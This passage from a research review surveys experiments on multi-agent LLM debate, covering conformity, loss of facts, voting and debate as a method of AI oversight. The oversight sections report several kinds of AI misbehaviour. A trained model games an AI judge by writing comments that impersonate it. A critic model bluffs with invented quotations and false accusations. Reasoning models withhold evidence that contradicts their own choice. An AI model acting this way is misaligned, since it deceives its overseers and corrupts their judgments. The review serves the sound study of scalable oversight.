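| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science, logic and accounting, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science, logic and accounting, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
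| Science, logic and accounting, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's mathematics score compared with a single answer, but self-correction raised it slightly more, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, though for Llama the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hao and colleagues found no such disadvantage with GPT-4o. Their teams were right on 77.35% of questions after either procedure, because peers' reasoning turned 107 wrong majority votes into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones. Debate still used 57% more tokens.

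Ministral did badly in mathematics because its agents often gave up right answers. An agent that had the right answer switched to a wrong one 70% of the time after reading what its peers wrote. By the last round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer to 53% of the problems, but the team's vote was right on only 21%. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this difference the oracle gap, because a perfect judge could have picked the right answer whenever at least one agent had it.

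The gap is less meaningful for multiple-choice questions. If ten agents each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 94% of the time. The numerical answer to a mathematics problem is much harder to guess, so Ministral's result is better evidence that debating teams discard sound work.

These results concern identical agents without assigned roles. A critic with different information, or a tool for testing its claim, could offer something self-correction can't. Still, the experiment suggests a basic test for any such system, which is whether it does better than the same agents checking their own work.

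### Facts that drop out on the way to agreement

When a question has no agreed answer, a discussion can fail by losing the considerations that made people disagree. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues. They used GPT-5 to break each background text into short factual statements and mark those whose omission could change how someone understood or judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. The agents then talked for three rounds, and another model checked which facts still appeared in what they wrote.

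Before the discussion, the agents' statements together included almost all the important facts. After three rounds, between about a fifth and almost three-quarters of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose statements. The agents' positions also became more alike. The facts that remained were on average more abstract than those that disappeared. For example, a warning about double charges might remain only as a remark about reliability. A substantive objection can therefore become a token one without any agent rejecting it.

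Agents inevitably lose some facts when they write short statements, so Wan and colleagues also had agents write alone for three rounds. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the important facts when working alone and 68% in full discussion, so most of the loss came from the exchange. The "important" labels are less certain, since human annotators agreed with them only about 77% of the time. Some omissions may also have been sensible, because a good summary leaves out facts that no longer matter.

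After discussion, the team misjudged 19% of the dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full description. Some of these errors would happen anyway, because a model that was right once may be wrong when asked again, and the study doesn't report how often. A test with planted misinformation gives stronger evidence that discussion can do harm. GPT-4.1 recognised every false claim when it had the whole news article. But when one agent in a discussion argued from a false claim and the others each had part of the truth, 59% of the final outputs contained the falsehood. Between them, the agents may have had the facts needed to refute it, but those facts no longer appeared together in the discussion.

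Agents can also fail to disclose facts. In the hiring task, Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well, but gained more from discussion than the stronger models did.

Mixing models from different companies slowed the loss of facts. On the news issues, a team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 still had 60% of the important facts after three rounds, while a team of three GPT versions had 36%. The teams also differed in how capable their members were, so the mix of companies may not be the only reason.

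Wan and colleagues also told agents to be stubborn. These agents kept their opposing positions for longer but mentioned hardly more of the facts than other agents did. Their final positions alone would have suggested a lively disagreement, though much of the evidence behind it had disappeared from their statements.

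## Whether stated disagreement changes what agents conclude

If the maintainer of the online shop tells two reviewing agents to be tougher on each other, the log will probably contain more objections. But if both agents keep their original verdicts, the maintainer could have collected those verdicts at the start, and the argument is worth running only if somebody reads it.

Qian measured what agents say in a debate separately from what they conclude. The experiment used 50 opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. One was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each model in a committee of two or three first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph defending it. The models then took turns replying to one another. On each turn, a model received a friendly instruction (look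 for common ground and concede good points), a hostile one (stress-test every position and don't agree just to be agreeable) or no instruction about tone.

Qian took five measurements:

- the label a member gave its own reply, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with the message it was answering
- the level of agreement that an outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found in the reply without seeing that label
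- whether the member's option or main conclusion had changed since its previous turn
- the probabilities that two of the models gave to the survey options and to ratings of their own earlier paragraphs
- whether the member's option on its last turn differed from its initial one

### Harsher replies, same answers

The table gives results for debates between two members, drawn from three kinds of committee.

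| Models in the committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, no tone set | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning towards disagreement, hostile | Turns on which a member switched option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

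Across committees of both sizes, members strongly agreed in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. But in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, a member chose the same option in its last turn as in its first.

Gemini gave 82–92% of replies the same rating as the member who wrote them, so the change in tone was visible in the text as well as in the labels. But it rated about a quarter of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement, so some of the reservations members reported barely showed in their replies. Hostile instructions mostly led copies of one model to qualify their agreement, while models from different companies more often disagreed.

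An agent can improve its reasoning without changing the option it chose. On the university question, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement from the start. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university education is a fundamental human right. Inkling accepted the objection and rewrote its paragraph to argue for equal access instead, but kept the same answer.

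The low rate of switching also reflects how little the members disagreed. Even with no tone instruction, they strongly agreed with most of the messages they answered, and a member whose peer shares its view has no reason to switch. Calculated from Qian's counts, the switching rate after messages that leaned towards disagreement was roughly 22% for copies of one model, 21% for models of one family and 11% for the mixed pairs. Members were therefore less rigid than the overall rates of 4–5% suggest.

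Most of those switches accompanied an outright concession. Members that strongly agreed with a peer's pushback switched every time in the first two kinds of committee and 55% of the time in the mixed one. Members that kept leaning towards disagreement switched in at most 3.1% of cases. The concessions were few (16 to 20 turns per committee type). The prompt also required members to keep their reply, option and paragraph consistent, so a concession and a switch are nearly the same event recorded twice. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the argument caused either.

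Qian reproduces one concession in full. Terra had called homosexuality "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that people who ask this question usually want to know whether same-sex relationships are acceptable, and that Terra's answer might sound evasive. Terra then changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Its opinion of same-sex relationships had barely changed, but it had accepted Inkling's reading of the question.

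Qian's results show how far debate moved the agents, but because these questions have no right answers, the results don't show whether an agent should have switched or held firm.

### Opposition to order

In ordinary debates the members chose how much to disagree. In a further test, Qian privately instructed one member, the challenger, to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The challenger had to give concrete reasons and could not quibble about wording. The other member, the recipient, then replied without knowing about the instruction. Qian did this at 300 points in debates between the mixed models and compared each result with what happened at the same point in the original debate.

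| | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agreed with the recipient | 52.3% | 0% |
| Recipient strongly agreed with the challenger | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient leaned towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient switched option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Recipient's main conclusion changed, as judged by Gemini | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Forced opposition roughly tripled the share of recipients that leaned towards disagreement, but led to only about four more switched answers in 300 cases. Anyone judging the debate by its transcript would have mistaken agreement for a real dispute, even though the final answers were almost the same as without forced opposition.

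The recipients' 7.7% is also lower than the roughly 11% that followed unforced disagreement in the mixed pairs. The gap could be due to chance, and the two figures come from different turns, but there are reasons to expect it. A member that disagrees unprompted has probably found something to disagree with, whereas the forced challengers often had to attack a conclusion they had just endorsed. Recipients could also read the challenger's initial answer and earlier replies, so many could see that it was arguing against its own stated view. In Nemeth's experiments, people gave less weight to an objection when they knew someone had asked for it. These recipients didn't know the disagreement was requested, but they may have had reason to suspect it.

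A member's chosen option is a coarse measure, so Qian also looked for smaller changes in the two models whose output probabilities were available, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The probability of the option a member already held stayed high. After pushback, it rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by an average of 1.3 for Inkling. Qwen's probability for its chosen option rose far more at the start of the debate, from 46% when the input contained only the question to 93% once it included the model's own first answer. Qian attributes this rise to the model having stated an answer, which apparently mattered more than anything a peer said later.

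A further test compared a peer's real argument with neutral filler of about the same length, made by repeating a sentence about a moderator noting the time. The rest of the input was the same. The model then rated its own earlier paragraph from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's was 6.97 after the filler and 6.84 after the argument. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 pairs, while Inkling's stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52.

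Arguments made Qwen less attached to its reasons and left Inkling almost unaffected. The filler comparison rules out the possibility that any extra text would lower the ratings. It can't show that Qwen responded to the merits of the arguments, because a bare "I disagree" might have had the same effect. The forced arguments support that possibility, since they lowered Qwen's rating by 1.2 points, at least as much as unforced pushback did. To separate the effect of merit from the effect of opposition, a researcher would need to compare good arguments with bad ones, which is hard on questions without right answers.

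### Twelve jurors who would not agree

In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) staged the jury deliberation from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror slowly persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of killing his father. Each of the twelve agents played a juror from the film, with that juror's biases, main arguments and starting vote. The agents voted every twelve turns, and a run ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury.

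The lone dissenter argued for reasonable doubt in every run, and the jurors cited most of the evidence in the case. GPT-4o jurors still changed only about one vote per run, and instructing them to weigh all the evidence and not cling to a first instinct made no difference. With Llama 4 Scout, the same instruction raised the average from two vote changes to six. The only acquittal came from Llama jurors who had no assigned starting votes.

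Ersoz attributes the contrast to RLHF (training on human approval), arguing that GPT-4o has had more of it and is therefore reluctant to abandon a position. But the experiment did not vary training. The two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, and each condition had only three runs. Many other researchers blame RLHF for the opposite fault, deference to peers.

A hung jury is also weak evidence of stubbornness. The rule required unanimity, so a run could still count as a failure after six jurors had changed their votes. The prompt specified each juror's initial vote in two of the three conditions, and supplied the juror's biases and arguments in all three. A juror who kept voting "guilty" was arguably playing its role faithfully. The film also doesn't provide a correct verdict. Both models are well behind current ones, and the result is best taken as a reminder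 that a persona can keep an agent from changing its position, however good the opposing case.

### Debate compared with a vote

On questions with right answers, researchers can check whether agents' answers improve when they change during a debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a majority vote on five agents' first answers with a vote taken after the agents had debated, so any difference between the two comes from the debate.

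Across seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5 7B agent averaged 72.1%, five agents using the best form of debate averaged 73.8%, and five agents voting without debate averaged 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most of debate's advantage over a single agent could therefore be gained by having five agents vote.

The results varied by model and task. For Qwen, voting's entire lead came from a set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by about two points when the arithmetic problems were excluded. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents professional personas, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) and worse on school mathematics. These results suggest that debate among copies of a small model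 seldom beats a vote by much and sometimes does much worse. In Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o teams, debate was no better than reconsidering alone. It did score about one percentage point higher than a vote on the agents' first answers, but used twice as many tokens.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent spreads a quantity of belief over the possible answers. Let α be the amount on the right answer and A the total, so that the agent gives the right answer with probability p = α/A. It then sees n answers from the group, of which c are right, and adds one unit of belief to an answer each time it appears:

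p′ = (α + c)/(A + n)

If the agents it listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of c is np. Since α = pA, the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (pA + pn)/(A + n) = p

For example, suppose an agent has 6 of its 10 units on the right answer and sees five answers, of which three are right on average. Its expected belief in the right answer is then 9/15, the same as the 6/10 it started with. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its value can change but has no tendency to rise or fall. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy indeed changed little from round to round.

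Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because it makes their errors less independent. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 68% of the time, because individual errors partly cancel. If the agents instead talk until they all give the same answer, and each still has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

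The theorem's weak point is its rule for changing beliefs. The agent counts answers and ignores the arguments for them, so a proof of a double charge counts as much as a confident guess. That may describe small models fairly well, but debate is supposed to help through the arguments, and the theorem assumes they have no effect. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's private critique of what it has read. If that critique favours the right answer on average, belief in the right answer tends to rise. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) finds a similar upward drift when agents report their confidence, provided that confidence correlates with being right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi's theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, in which a single right answer in the first round can spread and let debate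 beat a vote.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether agents can tell a good argument from a bad one. Choi and colleagues showed how much this ability could help by freezing every right answer as soon as an agent gave it. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The method can't be deployed because it requires the answer key, but it shows that agents kept reaching right answers during the debates and then abandoning them.

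### A task on which debate helped

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Three or four agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They first proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time, revising their view of each before moving on. The agents voted on each character to decide the team's solution.

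| Characters in the puzzle | Team solved it before debate | Team solved it after debate | Average agent before debate | Average agent after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

Before the debate, the team's vote did worse than its average member. Voting makes a team even more likely than a single agent to give the agents' most likely answer, and Choi and colleagues' theorem in favour of voting assumes that this answer is right. On these puzzles it usually wasn't, so voting could do little to help, and discussion had much more room to improve the result.

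It is less certain that disagreement produced the gain. In the discussion, agents went through the puzzle step by step after first attempting the whole thing, and no comparison group went through the same steps alone. A stronger model was also available to break ties in the vote. Still, some results suggest that argument helped. Teams with no clear majority at the start ended up more accurate, other things being equal, much as the human committees choosing a pilot did better when their members disagreed. A second pass through the characters made no significant difference.

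Agents that belonged to a wrong majority varied widely in how often they reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Wu and colleagues had another model rate the soundness of the arguments, and agents that followed highly rated arguments finished with the right answer more than 90% of the time. This is partly to be expected, because sound arguments about a logic puzzle tend to lead to its solution, but it suggests that the stronger agents did more than follow the majority.

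### Why agents can be both stubborn and compliant

Agents gave way to their peers too easily in the experiments on withheld and abandoned objections, but Qian's committees and Ersoz's juries rarely changed their answers. Both findings can be true because the experiments differ in ways that affect how often this happens.

One difference is which questions the researchers counted. Hao and colleagues analysed only disputed questions, on which the model was evidently unsure, while Qian counted every turn, including the many on which nobody disagreed. The wording of the request also matters. On a set of difficult science questions, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Qian's prompt told members not to change their position merely because they had to report it. Some models are also much less stable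 than others. Without any input from peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on disputed questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

The protocol can matter more than any of this. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. After a model had answered correctly alone, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. In one version the model could still see its earlier answer, and in another that answer was replaced with a note that the model had submitted one.

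| Model | Gave in with its earlier answer visible | Gave in with its earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

On the same questions, the same model tended to keep its answers in one version and abandon them in the other. Three of the four models resisted their peers more when they could see their own earlier answer, which fits the jump in probability that Qian found once a model had stated an answer. Llama resisted less. The number of peers also mattered. A single peer changed a model's answer in at most 10% of cases, and most of Qian's detailed measurements come from debates with a single peer.

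Agents that gave in to the majority did not necessarily lose their original reasoning. Ni and Zou used a technique that reads from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce. In three of the four models, agents that had stated the majority's wrong answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their own right answer, although nobody had mentioned that fact. When Ni and Zou strengthened this representation in Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer returned in 41% of attempts, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated representation. They do not call this a belief, but it means that stated agreement, like stated disagreement, can be a poor guide to what else the model has worked out.

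The kind of task also matters, though less regularly. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with a real participant's answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in a chat mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao used the same set-up for a classroom discussion of the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held their opinions more firmly than the students had. This comparison had only five groups and 20 people.

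Agents can also converge on questions that have no right answer. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions of controversial topics from 697 groups of four people and had agents imitate the participants. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group, measured on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on an even smaller Llama model also drifted strongly towards agreement without being told to. These models are much smaller than most of Qian's, and Chuang's agents were playing other people. Either difference might explain why these agents moved towards agreement and Qian's members didn't.

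Agents sometimes agree without influencing one another. Shao repeated the Wason puzzle discussions with the agents' messages hidden from one another. In the chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% of groups to 31%, so most of it had come from the agents reading each other's messages. In the reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, because the agents were solving the puzzle separately and reaching the same answer. When Shao disguised the puzzle with neutral words, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

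Whether an agent should change its conclusion also depends on what the other agents know. Qian's members all read the same question and had no tools, so a peer could offer only points that the member might have thought of itself, and it was often reasonable for a member to keep its answer. In the hiring task of Mansuri and colleagues, each agent held findings that the others lacked, so an agent that ignored the others was discarding evidence. Qian concludes that developers should give agents different information instead of relying on different temperaments, but did not test this. In the online shop, if one reviewer has blocked the bank's reply in the test environment and seen two charges appear, the other reviewer ought to change its verdict at once. If neither has run anything, four more rounds of hostile argument will give the maintainer no evidence beyond two readings of the same code.

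## What judges and human overseers learn from assigned disagreement

When two agents have reviewed the same code, their argument may teach them little but still inform a maintainer who has not read it. Debate as a method of oversight relies on this difference between debaters and judge, since the judge in the game that Irving and colleagues proposed is weaker than either debater. Experimenters often assign the answers, so one debater may have to defend an answer it would never have given. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, the rules did not allow AI debaters to concede, so they had to keep making the best case for their answer whatever happened in the debate.

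When debaters are assigned opposing sides, one of them always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that someone objects. The judge can learn only from the arguments and how they fare in the debate.

### How an insincere argument can inform a judge

Suppose a developer assigns one agent to argue that the online shop's payment change is safe and another to argue that it isn't. The first agent would have rejected the change if asked, but it makes the best defence it can find, which is that the bank ignores a repeated request with the same reference number. The second agent replies that the new code creates a fresh number for every attempt, and cites the line. The maintainer reads the line and rejects the change. The defence was insincere and, for this code, wrong, but it led the maintainer to check whether the code reuses the reference number, which settles whether the change is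 safe. If the code had reused the number, the defence would have been right.

Let s be the probability that the defence survives the other side's reply when the change is safe, and u the probability that it survives when the change is unsafe. If p is the maintainer's initial probability that the change is safe, then

P(safe, given that the defence survives) = s·p / [s·p + u·(1 − p)]

With invented values of s = 0.9, u = 0.3 and p = 0.5, a defence that survives raises the probability from 50% to 75%, and one that fails lowers it to 12.5%. The debater's sincerity isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it changes s or u, for instance because an agent argues badly for a view it rejects. But on the subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models tended to cite more evidence and engage more with their opponent when they argued against their own view.

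The maintainer learns nothing if s and u are equal. That can happen if both agents wrongly believe that the bank recognises duplicates by their amount, because neither will then mention the reference number. It can also happen if the maintainer can't read the code well enough to tell a refuted defence from one that survived. If the maintainer favours the longer or more confident argument, whether a defence survives depends on how it is written.

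### Debaters who can read what the judge cannot

Early experiments often used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long passages, and let the debaters but not the judge read the passage. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used longer debates and let the judge decide when to end them. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

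Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the passage from the judge and had stronger language models debate while weaker ones judged. Debate improved the judges' accuracy, which rose further when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant lines, which is useful but doesn't require disagreement.

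*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with an adviser that could choose its answer than with a debate in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it.

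Advisers that chose a wrong answer themselves misled judges more than advisers told to defend one. Models may argue more persuasively for answers they would give themselves. It may also be that advisers choose wrongly mostly on hard questions, where judges are also likely to be wrong, whereas experimenters assign wrong answers to easy questions as well. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that sincere error is more dangerous than assigned error.

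### Judges who have to check

Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the proposer and showed judges the whole programming problem or visual puzzle. The same model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged whether the proposer's answer was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, and had transcripts reviewed to see whether the judge worked anything out for itself.

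| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge checked, without a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
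| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. These judges improved mostly by endorsing fewer wrong answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this. These judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony. A critic can therefore make a judge check less, just as a maintainer in the online shop might stop running tests because an agent has already complained.

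Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt, and a simpler one cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. A second defender of the answer did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit didn't come only from giving the judge more text.

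Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as those who also read the rebuttals. For a maintainer, one careful critique may be as useful as a long exchange, and it takes less time to read.

### What people learn from strong debaters

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that the public knows little about. Each participant chose which of two statements was true. In the basic debate condition, the participant then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, and chose again. One topic was supersonic airliners, and a participant who thought none had ever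 existed would be inclined to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. They asked language models the same kind of question. The model results below come from tests without a planted belief.

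| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People who questioned a single adviser did not improve; their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs that one-sided advice left in place. But the debate group still got more than four in ten questions wrong, when guessing would get half wrong. That group had also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

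Most of the judge models already knew the answers, so they could learn little from the debate and might be confused by it. Gemma, one of the smallest, ended up doing no better than chance. None of these judges is a current model, but the pattern should worry a developer who wants to use a small, cheap model to judge a debate between larger ones.

Planted beliefs made the results harder to interpret. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when a prompt told it to hold a true general belief, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. The judge seems to have used the debate to find support for what it had been told. But it was following an instruction, so it may have been playing a mistaken person rather than reasoning like one. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when it was given the same kind of false belief.

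Carro and colleagues also had people discuss the question in groups after reading the debate. Individual accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Further assigned argument also added little. When each person instead deliberated with two language models, one assigned to each statement, accuracy went from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

### Length, order and bluffing

To test judges' biases, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues wrote debates about four short detective stories with known culprits (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants who judged the debates had not read the stories. In the manipulated versions, one side used an anchoring framing, a logical fallacy, professional-sounding jargon or a longer argument. The researchers manipulated the right side's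 argument as often as the wrong side's so they could separate the effect of style from that of truth.

The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion.

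Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had been manipulated. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48% compared with 63%). Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed for each story, so differences between the stories may explain part of this gap. Among participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nobody told participants what to focus on, so the first group may just have been more careful readers.

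Language models have similar weaknesses when they act as judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, compared with 12–15% for the stronger MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless text fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they share. The paper estimated that the correlation ρ between the errors of jurors from the same model was about 0.7 for MiniMax and above 0.94 for Qwen3. A standard formula converts a panel of n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

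n(effective) = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five MiniMax jurors are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, and five Qwen3 jurors to barely more than one. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

The experiments so far gave the debaters no chance to learn what a judge falls for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model when a judge model approves its answers, and a model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Google DeepMind's researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. In one role, "Alice", it wrote solutions. In another, "Bob", it argued that they were wrong. A weaker model, which did not learn, voted eight times on each solution.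 If a share r of the votes went to Alice, then

Alice's reward = r and Bob's reward = 1 − r,

before any penalties for format or length.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without Bob, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The main benefit of including Bob was that accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

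Bob became a less useful critic during training. Early on it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the reward had overridden that instruction. Some of its objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The judge could still learn from Bob because the judge worked through the solution and the objections step by step, and the quibbles rarely won a majority of its votes.

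When the researchers made the judge answer briefly and without reasoning first, Bob turned to bluffing. It easily fooled the judge by inventing quotations, falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem and putting its accusations in bold capitals. Giving Alice a chance to reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but the judges in their successful pairs could check claims for themselves, and a reply may matter more when the judge can't.

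Bob could win even more easily by writing more. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Bob was slow to learn honest persuasion when the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. Yet it readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, so a critic may recognise a flaw and still be unable to convince the person who has to act on it.

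### Scoring the reasoning instead of checking it

An overseer who can't check an argument might ask another model to grade it. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) propose to test whether such grades track correct answers in essay marking, mathematics and factual questions, but the paper reports no result on this. Its experiments cover only essay marking and compare the grades with the debating agents' confidence, not with the correct marks.

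In those experiments, one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a range of marks and another, the auditor, challenged its reading of the essay. GPT-5-mini graded both on whether they followed instructions, justified their claims and cited the text. The researchers measured each agent's confidence by the probability it gave to each piece of text as it wrote. The average correlation between confidence and grade was 0.34 for the first agent and 0.18 for the auditor. These averages are on the high side because the researchers tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each grade.

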